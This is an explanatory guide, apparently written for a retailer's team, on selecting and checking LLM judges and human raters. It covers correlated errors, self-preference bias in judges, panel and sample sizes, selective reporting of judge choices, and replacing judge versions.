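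It is hard to predict which judges will differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. The paper's regression implies that this rises to about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. In a second set of 349 models, company mattered more (7 points) and accuracy less (5 points). Choosing judges from different developers is still sensible, but the most accurate judges may make similar errors even if they come from different developers.

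Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and found an average correlation of about .65 between the models' errors. This figure probably overstates how strongly the models' own mistakes correlate. Each error is the difference between a model's rating and a human's, so any mistake in the human rating appears in every model's error. If human mistakes vary as much as each model's own, the errors will correlate at .5 even when the models' mistakes are independent. The team should measure error correlations on replies with carefully checked gold labels.

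Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two commercial "decision models" against LLM judges. Errors correlated across the two types, and judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at high reasoning effort. The data could not show whether the cause was literal reading, conventions the rubric left unstated, or disagreement among the human raters.

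Choosing judges purely for diversity can let in inaccurate ones, since even a judge that tosses a coin makes errors unrelated to anyone else's. A practical test of a third judge, Z, is its accuracy on the replies where X and Y disagree, because Z can change the majority verdict only on those replies. If X and Y are equally accurate, each is right on half of them, so the majority of all three judges is more accurate than X alone only if Z is right on more than half.

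How much a third judge can improve accuracy depends on how often X and Y disagree. Suppose X and Y are each right on 80% of replies. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of replies, and a third judge that is right on 80% of those raises accuracy to 90%. If their errors correlate at .6, they disagree on only 13%, and even a third judge that was right on all of those would raise accuracy to 86%.

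### Two panels that gained little

Repeating one judge gives the least variety. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked the same judge several times and took the majority verdict. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading comparisons, the error correlation between repeats was .944 to .972 for Qwen3 models and .664 to .706 for MiniMax models, so five repeats are worth at most 1.05 independent votes for Qwen3 and 1.4 for MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was .463 with one vote, .475 with three and .482 with five.

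That example can't show how much correlation lowers accuracy, because the judge was right less than half the time. Combining five independent votes from such a judge would also lower its accuracy, to .43. The predictions for all the single-judge panels are better evidence. On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by about 8 percentage points, while those that allowed for the correlation were off by less than 1. Panels of different judges also did worse than they would have if their votes were independent.

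*SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents review software design proposals, uses a stronger panel. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each check every grading criterion three times. Two people also independently checked 852 criteria and agreed with each other on 89.6%. A single model verdict agreed with a single person's on 89.9%. The majority of all nine model verdicts agreed with the first person on 92.4% and the second on 89.7%, so the eight extra verdicts raised agreement by about one percentage point.

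On the 763 criteria where the two people agreed, the panel matched them 95.8% of the time. In all 32 mismatches, the panel refused credit that both people had given. The published counts imply that both people gave credit on 211 criteria, so the panel refused it on 15% of those.

The panel may have applied the instruction against partial credit more strictly than the human raters did. But if the human raters are right, the agents' scores are too low, and adding judges that are just as strict would not raise them. Rankings are less affected, provided the panel is equally strict with every agent.

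### Judges that grade their own relatives

A judge can favour its own model family because they make the same mistakes, even if it has no preference for the family's style. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers by comparing them with their own answers. Suppose a judge marking this way gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and a weaker chatbot gets the same 20 and another 20 wrong. If both give the same wrong answer to 12 questions, the judge marks the chatbot right on 72 questions instead of 60. The judge would give a perfect chatbot 80 and itself 100.

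Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Judges overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones, and some especially overrated models from their own company, which tend to make the same mistakes they do. If the retailer's chatbot runs on a version of X, X may accept the chatbot's wrong answers because X would have given the same ones.

The obvious remedy is to stop each judge from grading its own model, but this can make the comparison worse. The scores that Zhu and colleagues published for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 show how:

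| Judges used | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five judges | 8.75 | 8.72 | Gemini by 0.03 |
| All except the model being graded | 8.47 | 8.73 | GPT-5.2 by 0.26 |
| The three judges that are neither model | 8.56 | 8.40 | Gemini by 0.16 |

Gemini is by far the most lenient judge. In the second row, its high scores still count for GPT-5.2 but not for Gemini itself. A team that excludes a judge for self-preference should therefore remove that judge's ratings of every system in the comparison.

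A judge that rates its own model's answers doesn't always need to be excluded. It may prefer those answers because they are better, so the team should check whether it overrates them compared with human ratings. If judge X passes 6% more of its own chatbot's replies than Ana, a human rater, does, but the same number of another chatbot's, the team should not use X to compare the two chatbots.

Both benchmarks with chosen panels leave this question open. In Cohen and colleagues' ranking, the top model is a version of Mistral Small, and another version is one of the three judges. In *SLR-Eval*, Claude Opus 5.5 supplies a third of the verdicts and has the highest score (.447), and another Anthropic model is second (.420). Neither result proves favouritism, since a model that judges well may also perform well. *SLR-Eval* recalculated its rankings under four other scoring rules, but never with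 a judge left out, which would have been the more useful check.

### Human raters who disagree

When a human rater has low agreement with the others, it is better to talk to the rater than to dismiss them for it. Suppose Ben fails 12 replies that Ana passes. When he rereads them without seeing his earlier verdicts, he passes five. He had failed another three because he misremembered the deadline, which they state correctly. He still fails the last four because he finds them curt, and he can point to the criterion they break.

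The first five are a repeatability problem, and shorter sessions or a clearer rubric may help. The next three are a reason for retraining on the returns policy. The last four are a dissenting view, and retraining Ben until he passes them would raise agreement by hiding that view. Cohen and colleagues' procedure for their students is a good model. Each student scored alone, explained any disagreement in a moderated discussion, and could then revise or keep the score. The team should still calculate agreement from the ratings it locked before the discussion.

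After retraining Ben, the team should test him on new replies. It can drop him if he still contradicts himself or the company's records more often than a limit set beforehand allows. It should not drop him for disagreeing with X and Y, because the human ratings would then lose their value as a check on the judges.

For questions of taste, the composition of the group matters more than any one rater's consistency. If 30% of customers find curt replies rude, two experts who don't mind them will agree perfectly and miss the problem. The team should recruit raters from among its customers and report pass rates for each group with a different view. It could also test each judge against each group. (Offering a "could go either way" option avoids rejecting a judge merely for how it handles ambiguous replies.)

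The non-experts in the RAND study were administrative and research assistants. Its researchers recommend larger samples that resemble the people who would otherwise do the grading.

### How many replies people should label

The number of human labels needed depends on how close the candidate judges are in accuracy. With 100 random replies, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 85% is about 7 points either way, and with 400 it is 3.5. A hundred labels are enough to reject a bad judge, but choosing between two good ones takes more. Suppose exactly one of judges X and Y is right on 13% of replies, and X is truly 5 points more accurate. To detect that difference four times out of five, the team needs about .13 × 2.8²/.05² ≈ 400 labels. If it can collect only 100, it has little basis for preferring either judge and might as well keep both.

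Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, offer a way to get more from a small number of labels. It applies when the team wants to know how well a judge agrees with people across a whole set of replies:

1. Have the judge and several other models grade every reply.
2. Calculate the judge's average agreement with the other models on the whole set.
3. Draw 20 random samples of the size that people can label, and calculate the same agreement on each.
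4. Give people the sample whose agreement is closest to that of the whole set.

If X's average agreement with the other models is .70 overall, a sample of 60 replies where that average is .58 probably contains too many hard replies, and a sample where it is .82 probably contains too many easy ones. The method avoids both kinds of sample. Across 15 datasets and four agreement coefficients, it reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% compared with choosing at random. This is equivalent to matching the accuracy of random choice with 32.5% fewer labels, or about 68 instead of 100.

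The method beat random selection less often when Unell and colleagues tested only whether a judge was above the threshold for use (65% of comparisons) than when they estimated the coefficient (84%). It works to the extent that samples with unusual model ratings also have unusual human ratings. If the models' ratings are unrelated to the human ones, the chosen sample should be about as good as a random one. The method doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate, so a team that plans to correct its pass rate with the same labels should use a plain random sample.

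### Choosing a judge after seeing the answer

Even careful selection can produce false findings if the team keeps trying judges until one gives the result it wants. To measure how much the choice of model and prompt can matter, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with labels from each of 18 models under each of five to seven prompts. The retailer's comparison has the same form, but compares two chatbots instead of two parties.

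Labels from GPT-4o, the best model in the study, showed a significant difference for 26% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. The average of the two error rates, 26% and 36%, is 31%. For the smallest models, the average was 50%.

This measure is strict because it counts a p-value of .04 with human labels and .06 with the model's as a wrong conclusion. Errors were most common near the .05 threshold, and the models are now old. But errors were still frequent far from the threshold, and the human labels were unusually clear because Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which people disagreed.

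They also report that, for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. This is less surprising given that there were about 100 combinations to try. The seven best models alone could produce a false difference for 69.7% of those hypotheses, which is more worrying because a reader would find any of the seven a reasonable choice.

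The usual checks helped little. Agreement among the human raters did not predict which tasks were risky, and passing Calderon and colleagues' test for replacing an annotator did not guarantee correct conclusions. Choosing the model that best matched a sample of human labels lowered the risk by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. Using 100 human labels and no model labels reduced false differences to about 10%, but such small samples miss more real differences.

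Three safeguards follow for the retailer:

1. Choose the appraisers on one set of labelled replies and measure their accuracy on another. If ten judges are all truly 85% accurate and make independent mistakes, the best of them on 100 replies will appear to be about 90% accurate.
2. Write down the judges, wordings, exclusion rules and analysis before grading the replies that will decide the question. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering these choices publicly for research.
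3. Report the result for every appraiser, including any the team tried and rejected. If the new chatbot is ahead by 6 points according to X1 and behind by 2 according to Y2, the managers need both numbers.

The second safeguard matters even with four appraisers. If the chatbots are equally good and each appraiser has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a difference, picking whichever appraiser shows one raises the chance of a false result to as much as 20%.

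### Replacing a judge

A new version of a judge counts as a new appraiser, even if its name is similar. The essay audit found that every replacement changed severity, and Yang and colleagues found that newer or larger versions aren't reliably more accurate. They compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four sets of judgments. Of 18 tests between neighbouring versions, only two showed a clear gain, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next. On one set, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest (.769 against .779). The best judge also differed between sets, so a general ranking of models isn't enough to choose one.

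None of the nine tests between MiniMax releases found a significant difference, but the releases are not necessarily interchangeable. Suppose the old and new versions of X grade 200 replies with gold labels, and the new version corrects 14 of the old one's mistakes but makes 6 new ones. Its accuracy rises by 4 points, but the exact test for such paired counts gives a p-value of .12, so the team can't claim an improvement. Still, 20 verdicts have changed, and if most of them concern returns, the pass rate for that topic may have changed substantially.

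When the team grades its saved replies with both versions, it should also repeat the old version's ratings to see how many verdicts change without any update. It should also check the new version's position bias, its error correlation with Y and the share of its answers that the software can read. Yang and colleagues also recommend reporting what happens to unreadable answers. In their experiment with debating judges, the software recorded an unreadable first verdict as "A" and didn't count how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of the apparent gain, up to 32 points of accuracy, came from the debate.

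If the old version is no longer available, scores from before and after the change are not comparable until the new version has regraded the old replies.

### Decisions for the retailer's team

| Situation | Decision | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| No gold labels, and a simple task with explicit criteria | Shortlist judges by mutual agreement | Compare them with people on a random sample |
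| Questions of fact, with records to check against | Choose the judge and prompt that best match verified labels | Measure accuracy on replies not used for choosing |
| Two judges too close to separate | Keep both | Report their results separately as well as the average |
| A possible third judge | Add it if it is right on more than half of the replies that divide two equally accurate judges | Use gold labels for those replies |
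| A judge related to one of the systems | Remove it from the whole comparison, unless human ratings show no favouritism | Recalculate the ranking without it |
| Several equivalent wordings | Keep several and average them | Remove any that changes the criteria or produces unreadable answers |
| A person who contradicts the records or their own verdicts | Retrain, and drop if the problem persists | Test on new replies against a limit set in advance |
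| A person who dissents consistently and can explain why | Keep | Report the view separately |
| Questions of taste | Recruit raters from the people affected | Compare each judge with each group |
| A new version of a judge | Treat it as a new appraiser | Grade the same saved replies with both versions |
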